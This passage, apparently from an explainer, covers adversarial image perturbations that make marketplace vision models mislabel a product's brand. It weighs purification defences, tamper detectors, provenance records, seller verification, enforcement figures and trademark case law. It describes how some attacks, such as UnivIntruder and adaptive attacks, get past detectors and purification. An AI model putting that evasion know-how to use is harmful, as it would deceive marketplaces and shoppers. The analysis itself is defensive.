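A marketplace can also clean each picture before its model receives it, without changing the model. One cleaning method, DiffPure, adds noise to drown out the attacker's pattern and then uses an image generator to remove the noise. Another, TPAP, computes a small change to counteract the attacker's. Xu and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, together with IG-Defense, which adjusts selected signals inside the classifier instead of changing the picture. The table shows the results before and after each defence.

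| Method | Ordinary pictures classified correctly | Altered pictures given the attacker's label | Altered pictures classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 71.1% → 64.8% | 79.1% → 18.7% | 5.8% → 27.4% |
| IG-Defense | 76.2% → 52.3% | 83.4% → 11.2% | 5.1% → 31.3% |
| TPAP | 69.8% → 32.4% | 70.6% → 0.6% | 7.5% → 5.2% |

TPAP almost eliminated the attacker's label, but about 95% of the altered pictures still had a wrong label. It would therefore remove the false brand from the white trainers but do little to stop a counterfeiter from hiding a logo.

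These defenses cause more errors on unaltered images. If each of Shopify's 10 million daily product updates came with one photograph and the ImageNet figures held, TPAP would produce about 3.7 million additional wrong labels a day, and DiffPure about 630,000. Brand recognition is a different task, so the real numbers would differ, but even a drop in accuracy of one percentage point would add 100,000 errors a day. DiffPure also has to run an image generator on every picture.

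Adding random noise takes much less computation. When Malik and colleagues added it to pictures before an ordinary vision-language model processed them, the model's accuracy on altered pictures rose from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on unaltered ones. In their measurements, a computed change puts a picture's embedding in an unstable position, and noise tends to move it back towards the original's embedding. The similarity between the two embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. Noise may work less well on product photographs than on the general pictures in this test, because it can also obscure a logo that takes up 1% of the image.

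Attackers can adapt to cleaning by accounting for it when they compute the altered image. Malik and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, and it still helped. They report that it does not hold against an attacker who has full access to the model and designs the attack around the defence.

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later evaluation found that the original results for diffusion-based cleaning had overstated its protection. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) attributes this to AutoAttack, the standard set of test attacks, which could not obtain useful gradients through the cleaning process. Attacks that compute the complete gradients find more weaknesses but need a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) mentions one that kept two high-end graphics processors busy for two days.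 A seller of $60 trainers is unlikely to run such an attack, and would not have the marketplace's model anyway.

Some platforms do publish their models, however. Tencent has released the weights of all five WeMM-Ecom models, which lets other shops and researchers use them. An attacker could also compute alterations directly on them, without relying on transfer from a general model such as CLIP. Xie and colleagues do not state whether the public versions are identical to those WeChat runs, but even similar models would be better surrogates than a general one.

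### Comparing the photograph with the rest of the listing

A marketplace can accept that a seller may have manipulated the photograph and compare it with the title, the text visible in the picture, the product code, the price and the seller's record, rather than try to make the photograph more trustworthy as the other defences do. Pixel changes do not affect any of these except, possibly, the text in the picture.

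The system can combine the evidence simply, using the rules of probability. It starts with the odds that a listing belongs to a brand, then multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is how many times more likely that evidence is if the product belongs to the brand than if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 listings for trainers belongs to a certain luxury brand, and the photograph of the white trainers is 100 times as likely to appear in a listing for that brand as in a listing for another. The photograph raises the odds that the listing belongs to the brand from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A classifier that considers only the picture might be very confident that the trainers are from the luxury brand, but most listings with such a picture would be for other brands because the luxury brand is rare.

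The system then checks the seller, who is not one of the brand's authorised dealers. If unauthorised sellers are one-twentieth as common among the brand's genuine listings as among other listings, this multiplies the odds by 1/20. The odds fall to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%, so the system does not give the trainers the luxury label.

The result depends on factors that a marketplace has to estimate from its own data. On a site for second-hand goods, most people selling genuine luxury shoes are not authorised dealers, so the factor might be 1/2. That would leave the probability at nearly 5%.

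The factors can also change once sellers learn to exploit the system. Suppose the photograph's factor is 100 because 90% of the brand's genuine photographs produce such a reading, compared with 0.9% of other photographs. If sellers altered another 1% of the other photographs to produce the same reading, the factor would drop to about 47. The marketplace would have to keep re-estimating the factor, and photographs from honest owners of genuine luxury shoes would count for less.

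Multiplying the factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a title that names the brand has a factor of 50. Combined with the photograph, it raises the odds to 5,000 to 999, or a probability of 83%. But a dishonest seller controls both the title and the photograph, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. The system should give more weight to evidence that the seller can't easily control, such as a sales history, and treat the title and the photograph as little more than one piece of evidence.

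A product code is better evidence of a product's brand than a title if the marketplace checks the code against a register, but a seller can copy a genuine code from a shoebox. If a seller does this, a separate price check may help, as it did in the tests on shopping agents.

Matching text and pictures is difficult. In one of Tencent's tests, models received a product's title and photographs and had to list exactly which photographs did not belong. The largest model was right 87.4% of the time. The smallest was right 77.2% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 38.5% when it answered immediately. A platform that processes billions of requests has good reason to prefer the small, fast version, even though it makes the most mistakes.

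Cross-checking works much better against false brand claims than against hidden brands. For the white trainers under a luxury label, the price and the seller contradict the photograph. But if a counterfeiter hides the logo, leaves the brand out of the title and gives no product code, the whole listing, including a low price, is consistent with an unbranded bag.

### Flagging altered pictures

A marketplace might prefer to detect tampering directly, whatever the seller's aim. One proposed test slightly changes copies of a picture, for example by blurring or compressing them, and checks whether the embedding stays about the same. The idea is that a computed pattern is fragile, so a tampered picture's embedding should change more than an ordinary one's.

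UnivIntruder's pictures pass a test that flags pictures whose embeddings move unusually far after small changes. Xu and colleagues found that their embeddings moved about as much as those of ordinary pictures, probably because the random rotations and shifts built into the attack also made its pattern stable under other changes. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding noise moved the embeddings of altered pictures much more than those of ordinary ones. Their attack was not designed to withstand noise. This test may therefore catch careless attackers but miss more skilled ones.

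Hiding a classifier's exact labels from attackers did not help much either, and a marketplace's brand names are public anyway. UnivIntruder needs a list of those labels, so Xu and colleagues tested it with some of them reworded, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for airplane. This cut its success rate by at most five percentage points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant labels made hardly any difference.

Vision-language models sometimes report tampering without being asked about it. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what was in their altered pictures, it described the false hen as an unnatural transparent layer in 24% of cases. GPT-4 did so in 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. These are old models, and the test did not measure how often they would report such layers in ordinary pictures.

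That false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate, because altered images are probably rare. Suppose a marketplace checks 10 million images and 1,000 of them are altered. A detector that catches 90% of the altered images and wrongly flags 1% of the others would look good in a research paper. But it would flag 99,990 unaltered images along with 900 altered ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would be altered.

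At one minute per image, checking the flagged images would take about 1,680 hours, or one eight-hour day for 210 people. Deleting them all without checking would punish about 111 honest listings for every dishonest one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make nearly half of the flags correct, but detectors set that strictly usually miss more altered images.

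An easier improvement is to run the detector only where tampering would matter. Suppose the photograph contradicts the rest of the listing in 1% of cases, or 100,000 listings, and these include all 1,000 altered images. The same detector would then flag 900 altered images and 990 honest ones, which a few people could review in a day. Assuming that these listings include every altered image is optimistic, because sellers who also change the title to match the photograph, or who are hiding a brand, may not create a contradiction.

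The share of altered images on real marketplaces is unknown, and 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. If the true share were 1 in a million, the detector would catch nine altered images while raising about 100,000 false alarms, and even the combined check would be hard to justify.

### Image provenance records

A provenance record documents where a picture came from, and its usefulness does not depend on how common tampering is. Typically, the camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how the picture was made and changed. The signature covers a code computed from the pixels, so if someone later changes the picture without recording it, the code no longer matches. Adobe has promoted such records through its Content Authenticity Initiative.

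For the white trainers, a valid record could show that a photograph came straight from a camera, with no computed pattern added afterwards. But nearly all sellers edit their pictures, and a record that lists brightening and cropping does not show whether the seller meant to deceive software. The marketplace also changes the pixels when it resizes and compresses pictures, so it would have to check the record on upload and then sign its own version.

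A missing record proves little, since older cameras don't create records and many programs strip them from files. A marketplace that required records would shut out honest sellers whose pictures lack them, but if it only preferred them, dishonest sellers could still upload pictures without them. Matching a picture to a known original can get around lost records, but attackers can then target the matching system, as the earlier attacks on image fingerprints showed. *ARIA* (2022) is an attempt to make this kind of matching resistant to deliberate changes.

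Records might be most useful against stolen photographs. If a brand signed its official pictures, a marketplace could notice when an unknown seller uploaded one. Legitimate shops also use manufacturers' pictures, though, so the marketplace would need to know which shops had permission. There seems to be no published measurement of how many product photographs carry such records or how much the records improve brand labels.

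Even a perfect record of a photo's origin and edits doesn't prove the brand of the product shown. Someone can photograph unbranded trainers next to a famous brand's shoebox, and the photo will be genuine, unedited and correctly signed.

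## Seller checks, image rules, removals and the law

A marketplace that can't rely on a photograph can still check who is selling, inspect the goods and act on complaints. These measures work even when the image model is wrong, so a seller who alters photographs has to get past them too.

### Brand registries and unit codes

Trademark owners can join Amazon's Brand Registry, which gives them tools for finding infringing listings and more control over their brand's product pages. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), brands can also use two related programmes, Project Zero to remove infringing listings themselves and Transparency to authenticate products with unique codes.

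A barcode number is the same on every pair of a particular shoe, while a unit code is different on each pair. If a counterfeiter copied the codes from one genuine box onto 1,000 boxes of fakes, all 1,000 would pass a barcode check. A system that records each unit code it scans would accept the first box and flag the other 999.

Unit codes would also catch the plain white trainers if software had filed them under a brand that uses such codes, because their boxes would have none. The codes don't help against a fake bag listed as unbranded, because nobody expects it to have one.

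Some marketplaces also require sellers to prove that they may sell a brand. AliExpress does this through a mandatory "brand authorisation" system. In July 2026, the European Commission found that the system was understaffed and that sellers easily circumvented it, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. The centre's account does not explain how sellers did so.

### Image rules

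Amazon requires a listing's main image to have a pure white background and to show the product filling at least 85% of the frame, without added text, logos or watermarks. Google's rules for merchants ban promotional text and watermarks on product images and require AI-generated images to keep the metadata that identifies them as such.

These rules forbid printing a brand name on the photograph, and Amazon's also forbid showing a famous brand's shoebox in the main image. However, Amazon allows props in the additional images, so a system that collects brands from all the photos in a listing could still include the brand on the box.

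The white background rule could also limit invisible changes, although Amazon does not present it as a security measure. Pure white means 255 for all three colours, so even an invisible computed pattern in the background breaks the rule. A marketplace could set the background back to 255 before its model processes the picture. In the simplified classifier described earlier, an attacker who could change every pixel could move the score by 4.7 points, and needed 3 points to make the classifier label the white trainers as the famous brand. If the shoe covers half the picture and the attacker can change only those pixels, the score can move by only about 2.4 points, which is not enough. Real classifiers don't treat all pixels alike, and a product that fills more of the frame would give the attacker more pixels to change.

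### Removals and lawsuits

Amazon reports that it seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025. Its Counterfeit Crimes Unit, which brings lawsuits and refers cases to the police, has pursued more than 32,000 "bad actors" since 2020, about 8,000 of them in 2025. Amazon also worked with Chinese police and brands on more than 70 raids on makers and distributors of fakes. The unit has taken action against sellers who used hidden links to sell fakes.

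These figures show that Amazon does a lot, but they don't measure how many fakes it misses. *Amazon Anti-piracy Seized 15 million Counterfeit Products Globally* (Calviño, 2025) reports that Amazon seized eight million more counterfeit products in 2024 than in 2023. The increase may be due to twice as many fakes, better searches, or seizures at a few very large warehouses.

Amazon said that in 2024 it blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before brand owners had to find and report them. This percentage can mislead because it leaves out infringing listings that nobody suspected, including those that successfully hid a brand. Suppose there were a million suspected listings and Amazon blocked 990,000 of them. If nobody suspected another 200,000 infringing listings, Amazon would have blocked only about 83% of all 1.2 million, but the reported figure would still be 99%.

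According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Seized More Than 15 Million Counterfeit Products in 2024*, Amazon also reported 35% fewer valid infringement notices from brands than in 2020, although it had more products on sale. The drop could mean that there were fewer fakes or that brands found fewer of them, since a fake is harder to find when the seller keeps the brand out of the listing.

Google publishes larger but less specific totals. In its advertising safety report for 2024, Google said it blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads and suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts. Those totals cover every kind of violation, from scams to banned products, so they are of little use for measuring counterfeits and can't be used to measure false brand labels.

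A regulator with access to internal records can test a platform's claims. The European Commission found that AliExpress overestimated how well its detection system worked. According to CDE Almería, the company relied on a single numerical indicator that did not adequately measure whether illegal products appeared or reappeared in similar forms. Many illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them.

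Test purchases are another outside check. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that the Commission bought products on Temu and that a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Listing photographs would not show these dangers. The purchases tested safety in selected product groups, so they don't provide an error rate for counterfeits.

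### What worked against counterfeit shops in search

The 2014 study by Wang and colleagues is still the best measurement of how interventions affect sellers of fakes. They collected Google's top 100 results every day from 13 November 2013 to 15 July 2014 for 1,600 search terms, in sixteen groups built around luxury and fashion brands.

The shops in the study reached customers through "doorway" pages, most of them on hacked websites. The doorways served Google's crawler a page full of brand names. Some forwarded shoppers to the shop, like the hacked sites in the illegal pharmacy trade. Others loaded the shop in a frame that covered the whole browser window. A crawler would miss the frame unless it fully rendered the page.

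Wang and colleagues fetched each page once as a crawler and once as a shopper, and compared the two versions. They added a tool that fully rendered some of the pages to find hidden frames. In eight months they detected 2.77 million search results that led through about 27,000 doorway sites to 7,484 shops. When they checked 1,800 results by hand, they found no false positives and 21 missed cases.

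The researchers also looked for the organised campaigns behind the results. They labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier to identify campaigns from the pages' code. It was 86.8% accurate in matching pages not used in training to one of 52 campaigns. It linked 58% of the poisoned search results to a campaign, but only 828 of the shops, about 11%. A few large campaigns therefore accounted for most of the results it could trace.

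The researchers tracked sales over time by starting 1,408 orders at 290 shops, stopping before paying and comparing the order numbers. This comparison gives an upper limit on real orders.

**Down-ranking.** Orders tended to rise and fall with a campaign's visibility in search. The clearest case was a campaign Wang and colleagues called KEY, which had up to 1,943 poisoned results a day. In December 2013 most of them dropped out of the top 100, and Google labelled about half of the rest as hacked. Orders fell soon afterwards, and the campaign's shops stopped processing them. The researchers could not tell whether Google had pushed the pages down or the campaign had stopped promoting them.

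Pushing results off the first page may not be enough to cut a shop's orders. For most of March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its shops' orders stayed high. A marketplace that corrected the white trainers' brand label would do more than one that lowered their rank, because the trainers would no longer match a search for the famous brand.

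**Warning labels.** Google labelled some results "This site may be hacked", but shoppers could still click through without another warning. The label appeared on only 2.5% of the poisoned results, partly because Google usually labelled a website's home page and not its other pages, where the doorways often were. Labelling every poisoned page on the labelled sites would have raised the share to about 3.7%.

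Google labeled few of the doorways, and often did so late. Those labeled during the study had already been active for 13 to 32 days on average, while a campaign's peak period lasted about 51 days.

**Domain seizures.** Brand owners went to court to take over the shops' web addresses. Two organisations acting for them, the law firm Greer, Burns & Crain and SMGPA, obtained almost 40,000 addresses in about two years. Wang and colleagues observed 290 of these seizures in their data, affecting 3.9% of the shops they had found. The table shows what happened to those shops.

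| Acting for the brands | Shops seized | Average time online before seizure | Shops that moved to a new address | Average time to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greer, Burns & Crain | 214 | 58–68 days | 130 | 7 days |
| SMGPA | 76 | 48–56 days | 57 | 15 days |

A shop that moved after about two months of trading and was interrupted for a week lost roughly 10% of its selling time. With SMGPA's figures, the loss is a little over 20%. Brands later also seized 81 of the 187 new addresses, but each round of seizures took time and legal work.

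Some sellers switched addresses faster. One campaign lost the address of its British Abercrombie shop on 9 February 2014 and pointed its doorways to a new one within 24 hours, while orders at three of its other shops stayed steady. The counterfeit Chanel shop whose visitor statistics were public had already switched to its second address when the brand seized the first on 11 July. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have done so as a precaution.

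The researchers conclude that both down-ranking and seizures can work, but that search engines and brand owners acted too slowly and against too few sites. They recommend acting against whole campaigns. Payments might be a place to start, since the researchers' own purchases went through only three banks, two in China and one in South Korea. The study is twelve years old and covers only Google, but its main lesson probably applies to marketplaces too, because a seller with several accounts can recover from losing one much as a campaign can recover from losing a site.

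### Laws that require sellers to identify themselves

Identity checks target disposable accounts directly. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has applied since June 2023. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it requires marketplaces to collect, verify and disclose information about "high-volume third party sellers" and give people a clear way to report suspicious activity. A seller counts as high-volume after making at least 200 sales of new goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within twelve months. The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and another ten to verify them. Once the seller's yearly revenue reaches $20,000, the marketplace must show buyers the seller's name and contact details.

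A false brand label that sold 20 extra pairs of $60 trainers a month would bring in 240 sales and $14,400 a year. Those sales alone would make the seller high-volume after ten months, but would not require the marketplace to name the seller to buyers. A counterfeiter who sells 20 bags a month and replaces the account every six months might never reach the 200-sale threshold unless the marketplace connects the accounts.

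Penalties under the INFORM Consumers Act can reach $53,088 per violation, and state attorneys general can also enforce the law, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*. In that first case, the government alleged that Temu failed to disclose enough about some high-volume sellers, such as their addresses, and did not consistently offer the required ways to report them, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025). Temu settled for $2 million and agreed to measures to ensure compliance. No second federal case seems to have followed by late 2026.

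The European Union's Digital Services Act requires seller checks regardless of how many sales a trader makes. Under Article 30, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a marketplace must obtain a trader's name, address, phone number, email address, proof of identity and payment account details before the trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU. It must also make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Small and micro enterprises are exempt, according to *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the CCPC, the Irish consumer regulator.

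These checks make it harder to open a new account after a closure, but sellers can get past them with forged documents. Counterfeiters in India used such documents to convince several platforms that they owned the brands they were copying, which goes further than giving a false name and address.

The Act also requires very large platforms to assess the risk that their services spread illegal products, and to take effective measures to reduce it. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, but the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the challenge in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025).

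The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists promises that AliExpress must keep for five years, including stronger identity checks on sellers, heavier penalties for those who use hidden links, and outside specialists to help find such links. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal goods. IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over illegal product risks* (2026) calls this the largest penalty under the Act to date, and reports that AliExpress considers it disproportionate and plans to challenge it.

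In that case, the Commission found that some malicious sellers deliberately put products in the wrong category because it had looser requirements, and that AliExpress's checks did not detect this before the products went on sale. Getting a product into the wrong category is one of the four reasons a seller might alter an image, but CDE Almería's account mentions no altered photographs. The sellers may simply have chosen the wrong category in the form.

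Temu received a €200 million fine in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the European Commission accepted the company's action plan in October. The plan requires Temu to examine "intentional manipulation and amplification" of illegal items, including sellers' use of its features to promote them. Altering photographs to rank higher in recommendations seems to fit that description, although the report gives no such example.

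In November the Commission issued new preliminary findings, and Temu can still reply to them. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu punishes individual stores, even though one trader can run several. So a trader who loses one store can keep selling through the others, much as the counterfeit shops in 2014 moved to their backup addresses.

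Law360's *Senate OKs Bill Letting CBP Share Counterfeit Shipment Data* reports that the US Senate has passed a bill that would let customs officers give marketplaces and brands detailed information about suspected counterfeit shipments. This could expose a seller whose listings show nothing suspicious, because the evidence comes from the parcel.

### When a marketplace is liable for a seller's infringement

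A fine under the Digital Services Act does not settle whether a particular listing infringes a trademark. IP Helpdesk notes that the AliExpress decision leaves that question open. Brand owners have to take the question to court, where they may sue the seller, the marketplace or both.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a marketplace does not itself use a trademark merely because sellers' offers on its site display it. The court also held that a marketplace can lose the protection EU law gives to companies that store other people's content if it plays an active role, for example by promoting sellers' offers or helping to optimise their presentation. The same can happen if it fails to act on facts that would have alerted a careful business to an infringement. Courts can order a marketplace to help end existing infringements and prevent future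 ones.

The same court went further in *Louboutin v Amazon* (2022), which concerned other sellers' advertisements for red-soled shoes. It held that a marketplace may itself be using the trademark if a reasonably observant visitor would connect the mark with the marketplace's own services, especially if the visitor might think that the marketplace was selling the shoes. Amazon displayed its own offers and other sellers' offers in the same way, with its logo on both, and stored and shipped goods for some sellers. The court considered these facts relevant but left the final decision to the national courts.

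American law is more lenient toward marketplaces. In *Tiffany v eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that eBay could be liable for sellers' fakes only if it knew, or had reason to know, about particular listings. Knowing in general that some listings offered fakes was not enough.

None of these cases involved software that identified the brand from a picture. If a marketplace's tool processes an altered photograph and adds a famous brand's name to the listing, the words come from the marketplace. A European court could see this as helping to optimise the offer, and therefore as playing an active role. The marketplace could reply that the seller had deceived its software and that it corrected the mistake as soon as it found out.

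### Can a picture that misleads only a machine infringe a trademark?

A logo on a shoebox or a brand name printed on the photograph is visible to people, so a court can treat it like any other sign. A fake bag infringes the trademark whether or not its seller blurred the logo in the picture. The difficult case is a photograph of plain white trainers in which people see no brand, but which makes a search engine file them under a famous one. No court seems to have ruled on such a picture.

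The nearest older cases concern keyword metatags, words in a web page's code that visitors don't see but search engines can read. In *Brookfield v West Coast Entertainment* (1999), an American appeals court barred a video rental chain from putting a rival's trademark, "MovieBuff", in its metatags. The court accepted that visitors would know whose site they had reached, but reasoned that the chain would have gained their attention through the rival's reputation, like a shop that puts up a road sign with a competitor's name and its own exit number. Lawyers call this initial interest confusion.

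European courts have disagreed about whether hidden words count as use of a trademark. In *Reed Executive v Reed Business Information* (2004), the English Court of Appeal found that the metatags did not infringe. Lord Justice Jacob left the wider question open, but suggested that "uses read only by computers may not count". In 2006, in a case about the business name *Impuls*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that putting the name in a page's metatags was an infringing use because it influenced which results a search engine returned.

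In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology* (2013), the Court of Justice later held that putting a competitor's names in a website's metatags was advertising under the EU's rules on misleading and comparative advertising. Although the tags were invisible to users and addressed directly to the search engine, they could influence what consumers bought. That reasoning fits an altered photograph well. It gives a competitor another basis for a claim, though it does not make the photograph a trademark infringement.

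Keyword advertising raises a similar issue, because an advertiser can pay to appear in searches for a rival's brand without mentioning the brand in the ad. In *Google France* (2010), the Court of Justice held that such an advertiser uses the trademark. The use infringes if an ordinary internet user can't tell, or can tell only with difficulty, whether the goods come from the trademark owner.

Famous marks have extra protection in the EU. In *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2011), the same court said that advertisers who offer imitations of a famous brand's goods may be taking unfair advantage of its reputation, while offering a genuine alternative is normally fair competition. A seller whose white trainers closely copy a famous shoe would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who sells an original design.

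American courts have become less willing to find that advertising on a rival's name confuses people. In *Lerner & Rowe v Brown Engstrand & Shely* (2024), a law firm had bought ads on searches for another firm's name. Fewer than 7% of those searches led to a click on its ad, and the appeals court considered this too low to show likely confusion. A false brand label might well produce similarly low click rates.

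Courts have also considered how search pages label their results. In *Multi Time Machine v Amazon* (2015), shoppers who searched for a watch brand that Amazon didn't sell saw other makers' watches. The court found confusion unlikely because Amazon had clearly labelled each watch with its maker's name. An English court reached a different result in *Cosmetic Warriors v Amazon* (2014), where searches for Lush cosmetics returned similar products with no notice that Amazon didn't stock Lush.

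A brand owner could use these decisions to build a case against the altered photograph. The seller set out to profit from searches for the brand, as in *Brookfield*. The trademark need not appear in the advertisement, as in *Google France*. And a message meant for software can still affect what people buy.

The seller's best answer is that the earlier defendants all chose the actual brand name, whereas the photograph contains no name or logo. The search engine's software produced the name. An American seller could also cite *1-800 Contacts v WhenU* (2005), where an appeals court compared a company's purely internal use of a trademark to a person's "private thoughts". The same court narrowed that defence in *Rescuecom v Google* (2009), when it allowed a claim against Google for recommending and selling a trademark to advertisers.

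The argument about who produced the name looks weaker if the marketplace displays it. If the page lists the famous name as the brand of the white trainers, shoppers see the trademark attached to another company's goods. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case against an Amazon seller whose listing someone else had changed to name another brand. The court held that sellers on Amazon must check their listings for such changes, and that the brand owner could obtain an order against that seller. A seller who caused the false label on purpose would probably be treated no better.

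If the marketplace shows the small maker's name correctly and the photograph only brings the trainers into searches for the famous brand, the outcome probably depends on the country. An American court would probably follow *Multi Time Machine* and find no confusion. An EU court would have to decide whether the picture counts as use of the trademark, which no case has settled.

The brand owner would also have to prove the photograph's effect on the search engine. Anyone can read a metatag in a page's code, but the effect of a pixel pattern depends on a model that the search engine keeps secret. An expert could show that the picture misleads public models, but the seller could reply that the search engine uses a different one. Emails or files showing that the seller designed the change to make a model link the picture to that brand might be more persuasive.

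A marketplace's own rules let it remove an image that misrepresents a product, whether or not the image infringes a trademark. In the EU, it has to give reasons and offer a way to complain, as Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act And Transatlantic Intellectual Property Enforcement* explains. An honest seller whose ordinary retouching had caused the software to misclassify the image could use that procedure to have the listing restored.
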